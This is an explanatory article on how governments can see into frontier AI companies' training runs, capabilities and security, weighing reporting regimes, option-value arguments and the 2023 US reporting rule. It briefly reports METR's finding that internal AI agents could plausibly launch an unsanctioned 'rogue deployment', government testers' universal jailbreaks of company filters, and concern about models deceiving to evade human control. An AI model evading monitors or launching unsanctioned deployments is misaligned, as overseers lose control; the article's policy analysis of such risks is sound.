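# Government oversight of frontier AI companies: visibility into training runs, capabilities and security

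## What governments can and cannot see inside frontier AI companies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies train such models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and early in a model's life only the company's own staff know what it can do. Some researchers and legislators propose that governments should know, in near real time, what these companies are training, what the models can do and how well the companies protect them. Laws, voluntary agreements and outside investigations already give governments part of this information, but how much they learn, and how late, varies widely.

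The main reason for the proposal is existential risk, the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Those who worry about it mostly have in mind systems that are better than people at most kinds of work, including deception, and that pursue goals nobody intended. In other industries, safety rules often follow accidents. After an aircraft crash, for example, investigators find the cause and the regulator changes the rules. Nobody could change the rules after an extinction, so a useful warning has to come earlier, while a government still has option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) contains one possible warning of this kind. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models for dangerous abilities, studied the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and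 OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. This is far from a catastrophe, but a government would want to know about it early.

### From plan to release

Before training a frontier model, the company decides on the architecture (the mathematical structure of the model), the data, the amount of computation and the objective that training will reward. Outsiders rarely learn of these decisions. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list early knowledge of a new training run among the business secrets that a careless disclosure could reveal to competitors.

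The next stage is the training run, a computation lasting weeks or months that produces a model or a major new version of one. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Staff can watch the model improve during the run, but outsiders have little information beyond rumour. Lawmakers who want to regulate this stage usually set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. A common figure is 10^26 operations. Training computation is a rough proxy for capability, since a company can also make a model stronger by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

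Companies test a model near the end of training or after it. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks. The company's safety framework is a written policy that sets out which risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger level. Anyone can read published frameworks, but the results for a particular model stay inside the company until it chooses to release them.

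Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, often before the public knows that the model exists. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) describe how much the model used internally can differ from the product that customers later get. Employees often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. The model may read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs. Much of this is automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. A fault in one model can then spread to its successors, because a model that generates training data or edits the training code can corrupt later models.

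Outsiders gain evidence of their own only when a model is released and users complain, researchers probe it, and journalists and competitors compare it with others. This is a problem for regulators because a company may never release a given model, and the stages before release are hard to tell apart. As Kwon and Casper point out, a model can move from experiment to daily reliance without any moment that clearly counts as deployment, so a law whose requirements begin at deployment may not apply for a long time.

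### The gap between internal and public models

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, but would not release it for months. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, uses this example to argue that companies first use their strongest models internally, where no outsider can see them, which leaves policymakers "flying blind". Companies have good reasons to hold a model back, including safety testing. But a model that can do the work of engineers and researchers may also be worth more to its maker as a private tool than as a product that rivals can buy, so the gap between internal and public models should widen as models improve. The newest models are also the ones most worth stealing. With a training run costing close to $1 billion, a state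 that wanted to lead the field would have to steal the weights before release.

The same commentary proposes treating the delay as a buffer in which security firms could use a new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers get anything as capable, which only works if someone outside the company knows the model exists.

A year later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) mentioned an unreleased system called "Model 2". Staff were using it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared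 with 50.3% for Mythos 5, the company's top model. The result should be treated with caution, since the earlier Mythos Preview had also outscored Mythos 5, with 54.8%.

By November the gap looked wider. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. Some staff wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, while others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, but some of the evidence is public, including an Anthropic mathematician's use of an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

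*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, takes a more relaxed view. It guesses that an insider's private information is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The lead used to be longer. OpenAI finished the main stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before release, and it kept o1, an early model trained to reason step by step, secret for ten months. Competition then pushed companies to release faster, and Anthropic published test results for Mythos a month after staff began using it. But Buck talks to company researchers constantly, so 2.5 months is a poor estimate of how far a legislator lags behind insiders. The post also predicts that the lead will grow again if AI speeds up one company's research so much that it no longer fears its rivals. In that case, the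 public may not get a say until the important decisions are irreversible. Reports from the second half of 2026 seem to fit a growing lead better than a shrinking one.

Governments cannot get some information through reporting rules because the companies don't have it either. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

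### Training runs, capabilities and security

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to list what a government would ask AI developers to report. Several of them worked at AI companies or policy institutes, and they wanted developers to routinely send safety information to governments, each other and independent experts. An official who received a worrying report would consult specialists, ask the developer questions, request or run further tests and, if necessary, recommend new standards. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues drew up questions specifically about models that companies use internally.

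| What the government would see | Data it could ask for | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Architecture, computation, data and objectives of current and upcoming runs | Kolt and colleagues |
| | Share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Charnock and colleagues |
| Capabilities | Evidence of deception, hacking skill or help with biological weapons | Kolt and colleagues |
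| | Scores on tests of AI research skill; how long a model works without human steering (seconds, hours, days) | Charnock and colleagues |
| Security measures | Security standards, staff screening, cases in which procedures failed | Kolt and colleagues |
| | Who can use the internal model; how the company monitors it; whether anyone has tried to make it fool the monitors | Charnock and colleagues |

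Security means keeping people from taking the weights and keeping the model from doing damage where it runs, and both risks are real. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of the company xAI. Security problems also take the longest to fix, and officials learn little from an assurance that protection is "strong" without a common scale, such as the five security levels of the research institute RAND.

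The companies have some reason to object to all this. Competitors could learn something about a company's strategy from the share of its computing power that goes to internal work, and Charnock and colleagues concede that a visible shift toward internal use could spur rivals to speed up their own automated research. They propose publishing coarse summaries and sending the detail to regulators through secure channels. To limit the burden of testing, they suggest new scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

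### Publishing and reporting in confidence

A transparency duty requires a company to publish information, while a reporting duty requires it to give information to a government body in confidence. A law can impose either duty without the other.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University proposes that companies publish the specification for how a model should behave, how they handle risks (with enough test evidence for experts to form their own opinion), and who has access to abilities such as hacking and military strategy. Information about the newest capabilities, and about incidents in which AI caused harm, may need to go confidentially to a body that can pass it to the right agency. Companies fear for their trade secrets and reputations, and the government may want time to prepare before an adversary learns what is possible. CSET still sees strong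 reasons to publish some of this sensitive material, because civil society cannot respond to what it does not know and heavy secrecy creates mistrust between countries.

Kolt and colleagues divide the information differently. Only government would receive details of development, while information on risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to developers that contribute reports themselves. They acknowledge that the categories overlap, since a new technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage. They also say the government must be able to keep the information secret, understand it, act on it and stay impartial. Secrecy is especially important because an office that holds every company's plans and weak points would be an attractive target for spies.

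### Four degrees of oversight

Advocates often call for "real-time" visibility, which can mean very different things. The reporting delay, the time between an event inside a company and when the overseer learns of it, is a more exact measure.

Periodic reports have the longest delay. Anthropic publishes its risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the August edition covered events up to 15 July. An event on 16 July would therefore go unreported for four to seven months if the next edition had the same one-month lag. Thezvi remarked that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while. The delay can be longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse from the August report that ran from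 May 2025 to April 2026, so the report's readers learned of it about fifteen months after it began. For periodic reports, "real-time" can mean little more than publishing more often.

Notice triggered by an event can cut the delay to days or hours. The event may be the start of a training run, a dangerous test result or a critical safety incident. Critical safety incidents are events that a law requires companies to report, such as theft of weights or loss of control over a model, though definitions differ between laws. Kwon and Casper, describing state laws as of January 2026, give deadlines of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and 24 hours in both where people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Gradual changes to a model may not trigger notice. For example, a company might assess a model in January and then adjust it every day through February. By March the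 model may have quite different abilities, but if the company judges each change too small to matter, it sends no notice. Incident notices also cover only failures, not normal operations.

With government access before release, officials no longer depend on the company's description, because they test the model themselves. Three public bodies matter here:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.
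- The UK AI Security Institute is the British government's body for testing advanced models and studying their risks.
- The AI Office is the European Commission body that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

Charnock and colleagues report that such access helped Anthropic and OpenAI strengthen their filters against misuse. The companies gave CAISI and the British institute non-public versions of the filters, and government testers found ways around them, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards across the board). "Real-time" at this degree means before public release, which may still be months after employees began using the model. Tests tied to release also don't cover models that the developer never plans to release, such as Model 2. AI Frontiers therefore recommends that CAISI's voluntary tests begin earlier in development.

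An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to that of its senior staff, has the closest view and could learn of an event the same day. Existing arrangements only approach this. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it saw internal performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data, employee surveys and interviews with roughly 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models. The public saw even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A government does not automatically know what an evaluator knows, and may learn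 it much later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) did not appear until November, when it disclosed METR's view that the company's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold, even though the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### Five questions for any regime

The degrees can combine, and a regime that looks strict on paper may be weak at one particular joint. Five questions bring this out.

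1. What does the overseer see? Underlying test data and a company's summary of that data are different things, and a law may cover released models while leaving internal ones out.
2. Who sees it? It may be a state emergency office, a federal testing body, a private evaluator or the public, with very different abilities to understand a technical report.
3. How soon? The answer is the reporting delay, counted from the event and not from the day the company finishes its paperwork.
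4. How does anyone check it? Some proposals rely on an independent verification organization, a private auditor, licensed by government, that checks an AI company's safety measures. Kwon and Casper found no independent means of verification in either the Californian or the New York law. They also describe a circle in a proposed federal law: officials could demand code and weights, but only from companies they already knew to be covered, and a purely internal model gives them no sign of that.
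5. What can the overseer then do? The powers range from asking a further question to issuing an emergency order, a temporary government order to stop or restrict the development, use or release of a model.

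## The argument from option value

A government has to start paying for oversight before anyone knows whether advanced AI is dangerous, and it may turn out to have wasted the money. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that it should pay anyway. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, and their essay rests on four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI has a real chance of arriving within ten years. The term means AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
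2. Nobody knows with any confidence what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the systems exist.

Winter and Bullock take the first assumption for granted. From all four, they conclude that governments should hold off on heavy regulation while they gather information, hire experts and prepare legal authority as fast as they can. The proposal is "radical" in its budget. In a version dated 20 April 2026, they want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". Three weeks later, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, quotes slightly softer wording ("an extraordinary amount").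 The reasoning in both is that a measure with a 5% chance of making the most important invention in history go better is worth the money, even though the money is wasted the other 95% of the time.

### Acting too early and acting too late

A government that regulates early has to predict how the technology will develop, and governments have done this badly. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of the act obsolete almost at once. Early mistakes can also last, because rules tend to stay in place.

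Waiting is risky because institutions underestimate exponential growth. For over a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry grew by about 25% a year. A government that waited for unmistakable evidence about AI would have to recruit specialists, set up secure testing and write new legal powers during an emergency. Winter and Bullock expect such a government to regulate harshly, incompetently or both.

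Their way out is to separate preparing to regulate from regulating. They recommend that governments start on these measures now:

- reporting duties for sensitive information and transparency duties for the rest, followed by audits of whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it;
- legal protection for employees who warn a designated agency about a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law;
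- secure channels for sharing information between agencies and with allied governments;
- "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs, and legal definitions that an agency can update;
- more government testing of models, and subsidies for independent evaluators;
- voluntary security standards for model weights, which the government could make a condition of federal contracts;
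- better pay and faster hiring for technical staff, and perhaps a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency;
- no broad federal ban on state AI laws until there is a federal rule to replace them.

The last item shows the reasoning most clearly. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a ban on state laws would probably stay in force even if it proved to be a mistake. Winter and Bullock prefer to leave the states free to act and have the federal government override particular state laws once they prove harmful.

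When LawAI announced *Radical Optionality* (2026), it conceded that some safety measures slow innovation, and it limited the proposal to those that impose no significant burden. Whether reporting qualifies depends on how much a government asks for. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned federal rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The detailed, regularly updated reports that Charnock and colleagues have in mind would take much more work, but reporting rules that require less work are also likely to give the government less information.

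### The economics of waiting

The essay contains no mathematics, but economists worked out the theory of option value in the 1970s. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the road will be worth 50 to the next generation, and the forest either 0 or 90 with equal probability. A planner who uses averages compares 50 with the forest's average value of 45 and builds the road. A planner who waits to learn the forest's value builds only if it turns out to be worthless, and so expects the average of 50 and 90, which is 70. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 20, and waiting is better if the delay costs less than that. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

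Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula:

option value = E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

Here B(0, θ) is the future benefit of leaving the land alone, and B(1, θ) is the future benefit of developing it. θ stands for whatever the planner does not yet know, and E means the average over its possible values. The first term is the benefit the planner expects from learning θ before choosing. The second is the benefit the planner expects from choosing without learning θ, based only on the average benefit of each option. The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns θ can always ignore it.

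The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. In Fisher's summary, a firm can build a factory today at a cost it will never recover, or wait one period to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. Building today must therefore be better than waiting, as well as better than doing nothing. Fisher holds that this is the same option value as in the forest case. A later reply, *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, splits the firm's gain into the value of new information and a gain from postponement that exists even without uncertainty. For AI, only the value of new information is a reason for oversight, because a government that postpones regulation saves some costs in the meantime whether or not it watches the companies.

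Two conditions from Fisher's analysis apply here. Waiting has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting and the decision is still open when they learn it. Bernanke's rule, in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), is to commit once the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information from waiting. The theory is also simplest for all-or-nothing choices. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) notes that some of the conclusions change when a planner can develop a little at a time. Regulators, too, can usually restrict a little at a time.

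This theory is difficult to apply to AI. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that uncertainty about environmental harm will, in important cases, generally justify some restriction of the harmful activity. If training a dangerous model is like felling the forest, their result favours restricting training. Winter and Bullock, who treat heavy regulation as hard to undo, want to avoid such restrictions for now. Training a dangerous model and regulating heavily may both be hard to undo. The formula alone does not settle which one a government should put off, because that depends on the probabilities and the losses.

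### A worked example

Suppose the chance that AI is dangerous is 5%. Permitting dangerous AI causes a loss of 1,000, in arbitrary units, and restricting safe AI causes a loss of 100 in forgone benefits. Restricting dangerous AI or permitting safe AI causes no loss.

Without information, a government should permit, because permitting has an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 and restricting has an expected loss of 0.95 × 100 = 95.

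With perfect, timely and usable information, the government restricts AI only if AI is dangerous, so it loses nothing either way. Fisher's formula, applied to losses, gives the information a value of 50 − 0 = 50.

Real information is less useful. If a warning arrives in time in half of cases, and the government acts on 60% of those warnings, the value falls to 50 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 15. False alarms will reduce it further. If they occur in 10% of safe worlds and the government acts on them at the same rate, they subtract 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.60 × 100 = 5.7. That leaves 9.3 before subtracting the running costs of oversight and the harm from any abuse of power.

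In general:

net value = a × [p × L × t − (1 − p) × C × f]

This table gives the number each letter stands for and how far that number can change, with the others fixed, before no value is left.

| Number | In the example | Net value reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|
| t, chance that a warning of real danger comes in time | 50% | 19% |
| f, chance of a false alarm in a safe world | 10% | 26% |
| a, chance that the government acts on an alarm | 60% | 0% |
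| p, chance that AI is dangerous | 5% | about 2% |
| L, loss from unrestrained danger | 1,000 | 380 |
| C, cost of restraint in a safe world | 100 | about 263 |

The chance of acting multiplies both the benefit and the harm, so it changes the size of the result but not its sign. The sign depends on the terms inside the brackets. A government can do little about how dangerous AI is, but it can influence how early it gets warnings and how often they are false. The design of an oversight system matters mostly because it affects these two numbers.

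False alarms would be common even in this fairly favourable case. The probability of a timely warning of real danger is 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, and that of a false alarm is 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5%, so about four alarms in five are false. Acting on an alarm is still right, because unrestrained danger does ten times as much harm as needless restraint. But a regulator will find it hard to keep acting 60% of the time when most of its alarms turn out to be false.

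### The case for restrictions now

The example favours permitting partly because it assumes a 5% chance of danger. Above about 9%, restricting has the lower expected loss even without any information. At 20%, the expected loss is 200 from permitting and 80 from restricting, and information would mainly help the government judge when it could safely lift the restrictions. So people who disagree about whether to restrict AI today may disagree only about the probability of danger and accept the rest of the argument.

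They may also disagree about the stakes. Someone who counts human extinction as a loss of 10,000 should restrict even at 5%, since the expected loss would be 500 from permitting and 95 from restricting. Winter and Bullock use the size of the stakes to justify nearly unlimited spending, so they need to explain why the same stakes do not justify restriction. Their main reply is that the potential benefits may be just as large, since powerful AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If the benefits lost through restriction are also ten times larger, every figure in the example rises tenfold. Permitting is still better than restricting, and the 9.3 becomes 93, which makes the running costs look small. This is the strongest form of the argument for spending freely while restricting little.

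Winter and Bullock also doubt that restriction in democracies would reduce the danger much, because research would continue in authoritarian states. They also rely on a rule of thumb, which they admit is rough, that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. In a preview of the essay, they listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will likely outweigh its risks. The April version drops it from the list, but the advice to avoid early restrictions still depends on a similar assumption.

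Supporters of restriction also object that watching without the power to stop preserves nothing. In the example they are right, because if there is no chance of acting, the value is zero minus the cost of watching. Even people who oppose an immediate halt often want more than information. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill called it "extremely valuable to have the option to slow down AI development in the future". On Winter and Bullock's list, the if-then rules come closest to this, because they could require a company to stop when a model reaches a certain danger level. But a legislature would have to pass them first, and the slow pace of legislation, with 27 laws in 2023, is as much an obstacle to passing these rules as to repealing a bad law.

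Winter and Bullock reply that a treaty against frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so those who want one should back the milder measures and keep campaigning. In a shorter article for AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) adds that from a restrictive point of view the strategy does not go far enough but is still better than the status quo. This argument is persuasive unless the milder measures use up the political will for stronger ones.

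### Overreach and concentrated power

Critics on the other side fear that a government with the tools to regulate will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock cannot guarantee that it won't. They rely on oversight by elected officials, and argue that reporting rules, evaluations and hiring do not lend themselves to abuse. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with all their recommendations but disputes this point, arguing that a motivated government can turn a power into something far more forceful than its drafters intended.

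In the example, overreach appears as a higher rate of false alarms. If officials saw danger in 30% of safe worlds instead of 10%, oversight would lose 2.1 before counting what it costs. More staff would help only if they made the warnings earlier or more accurate. *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel 2026) warns that if incentives stay the same, an agency that uses AI may produce better-looking justifications instead of better decisions. The same warning applies to any increase in an agency's capacity.

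Flexibility also makes rule-making less democratic. Citizens lose a chance to object when an agency skips public consultation to update a rule quickly, and much the same happens when a legislature leaves a definition to officials. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this tension but argue that an unprepared government is likely to do something much less democratic, such as taking over AI development in a secret crash programme. As a safeguard, they propose supervision by elected officials, including the White House. A reader who replied to Bullock's article thought that American agencies already had too much of this supervision. The reader cited a Supreme Court decision of 29 June 2026 that ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, and argued that an agency will struggle to build an expert staff if the president can fire its leaders at will.

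Winter and Bullock take the concentration of power most seriously. A government could use its control over AI to entrench itself or punish its opponents, so they leave out emergency powers. Earlier writing on AI governance often recommended such powers because an AI-designed pathogen or loss of control over a model would require a very fast response. The essay does not propose expanding the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Winter and Bullock illustrate the danger of such powers with the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They note that the same actions might be needed in a real emergency.

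Even a small risk of abuse would change the answer in this example. If oversight raised the chance of a political catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 by one percentage point, the expected loss would be 10, more than the 9.3 that remained. Winter and Bullock reply that some measures, including skill at safety testing, help a government protect citizens without making it much more able to threaten them. They also favor laws that forbid officials to use AI systems that would carry out illegal orders. But information also gives a government power, since it could use knowledge of which company has the strongest model to decide which one to take over.

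The government keeps its existing emergency powers even if Congress adds no new ones. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball, a policy writer who now works for OpenAI, concedes that the government could in principle use the Defense Production Act to commandeer computing power. Leaving the law as it is therefore has two drawbacks. The government keeps a broad power that it could abuse, and it doesn't gain a narrower one designed for AI, such as the emergency orders in some bills before Congress.

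### Private regulators and free markets

Ball has argued that AI governance should rely on private mechanisms at least as much as on laws. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Clark proposed "regulatory markets", in which private regulators compete to supervise companies. Winter and Bullock support this approach, including independent verification organizations, because private bodies can hire more easily and adapt faster. But both proposals need a competent public office to license the private regulators and remove bad ones, and that office would need much of the same expertise and information. A group of companies also has no legal means to make a defector follow its standards. These points seem right, and they make private governance a reason to build public capacity, though perhaps less than Winter and Bullock want.

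The policy analyst Adam Thierer goes further and defends "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock concede that excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing air polluted by other energy sources. But nobody would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market, and they expect transformative AI to have military uses that may be just as important. The analogy persuades only people who already accept that AI could become this powerful. Winter and Bullock more or less acknowledge this when they say that the free-market position tends to depend on doubts about future capabilities.

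Defenders of free markets could make a better reply using the theory of option value. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1991) finds that irreversible investment is especially sensitive to risk, and that stable and credible policy may encourage it more than tax incentives do. A company that builds a data centre cannot get its money back if the government later restricts training. By keeping that option open, the government makes the investment riskier, even if it never restricts training. Winter and Bullock count the cost of their measures mainly in taxpayers' money and omit this cost to companies. Bullock does argue that companies might benefit if the government could regulate in a competent, targeted way when the public suddenly demanded action. If-then rules with published triggers would reduce the uncertainty further, because companies would know in advance what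 would lead to a restriction.

### Short forecasts

Winter and Bullock assume that transformative AI may come within ten years and that governments need years to prepare. If it comes in one or two years, much of the preparation will be too late.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has changed its estimates of when advanced AI will arrive several times since the spring. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), founder Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely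 arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. Even Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, had previously put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

The forecasters changed their minds because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This one inside assessment changed the forecasts more than months of public data had, which is good evidence for the value of information. Getting such information currently involves a lot of luck, since METR's findings depended on the access that Anthropic chose to give.

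In the worked example, a short timeline lowers the chance that warnings come in time. If that chance fell from 50% to 10%, oversight would have a net value of −2.7. But forecasts of a short timeline could be wrong, and a government has to plan for several possibilities. If a short timeline with a 10% chance of timely warning and a longer one with a 60% chance are equally likely, the average chance is 35% and oversight is still worth 4.8. The argument holds as long as longer timelines remain reasonably likely.

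A short timeline changes the order of the measures. A reporting duty or protection for employees who give warnings could bring in information within months of becoming law, but an auditing profession or a large technical staff takes years to build. The UK AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of CAISI, so Britain may be better placed than the United States to use whatever companies report next year. Voluntary access to models is also worth more when time is short, because it doesn't require legislation.

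The November forecast also strengthens the case for a power to slow development. Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, describes a slower roll-out as a way to give regulation time to catch up. On this view, a slowdown preserves options because it gives the other measures time to work. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough, and that a substantive regulatory response could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers to the public are appearing, but they don't specify what evidence would establish either condition. One reader of Bullock's article called deciding when to use the option "the harder problem".

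Governments now face this difficulty. Transformative AI may be imminent if Lifland and colleagues are right, but METR still judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models to be low. A government that waits for both conditions could lose the time in which a slowdown would help, and one that acts on the forecast alone could be responding to another of the many false alarms. Under if-then rules, it would at least have to choose the trigger in advance.

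## The first US rule on reporting training runs, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set the US government's first threshold for oversight of frontier AI. Companies had to report to the Department of Commerce if they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The order lasted less than fifteen months, and the permanent rule Commerce drafted under it never took effect.

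Researchers had already proposed the idea. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that regulators who know too little about an industry regulate the wrong things. It listed four remedies: voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, audits, and legal protection for whistleblowers. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. An appendix suggested 10^26 operations as a possible threshold and estimated that the computing for such a run would cost roughly $100 million or more. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, made a similar request to the White House in *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues). The submission asked for developers to report training runs above a threshold and for sellers of computing power to check the identity of their largest customers.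 Biden's order also used 10^26 operations as its threshold and called for identity checks on foreign customers.

### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), gave Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports on "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Companies had to report on:

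- current and planned training, and the physical and digital protection of the training process;
- who owns and holds the model weights, and how the company protects them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company did about them. Until official testing guidance existed, this meant any tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing events and self-replication.

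Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also handles export controls, proposed a permanent rule that would change some of the thresholds.

| | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any training run of more than 10^26 operations |
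| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Clusters | 10^20 operations per second, links above 100 gigabits per second, all in one data centre | More than 10^20 operations per second, links above 300 gigabits per second, in any number of data centres |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |

A cluster just large enough to be reported, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable. At a more realistic 40% of that maximum, it would take about 29 days. Officials could therefore have used the cluster reports to see who was able to train a reportable model within about a month, which would have been a useful check on companies that claimed to have no such plans.

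### The quarterly schedule

The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would require each company to email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October, naming any above-threshold training run or cluster it planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions on the topics in the order. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop sending the emails.

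Officials could have learned of a run up to six months before it began, whereas periodic reports on finished models give no advance notice. But the schedule worked much less well for decisions made at short notice. If a company decided on 16 April to start a run that day, its notice would be due on 15 July, 90 days later. Even if BIS sent its questions at once, the answers could arrive as late as 14 August, when a three-month run would already be over. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024) considered the quarterly schedule about right but doubted that companies could foresee their plans six months ahead. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) warned in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that quarterly reports might miss a sudden breakthrough, and asked for additional reports when one occurred.

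BIS would have had some means of checking companies' answers, because the Defense Production Act, the law behind the order, allows the government to inspect records and premises and to take sworn testimony. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) warned its clients that companies that failed to report could be compelled to do so or criminally prosecuted. However, neither the order's reporting section nor the proposed rule gave BIS the power to stop a training run. Another law firm, Winston & Strawn, pointed out in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) that the reports would also give the government advance notice of activities whose exports it might want to restrict.

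### One confidential survey

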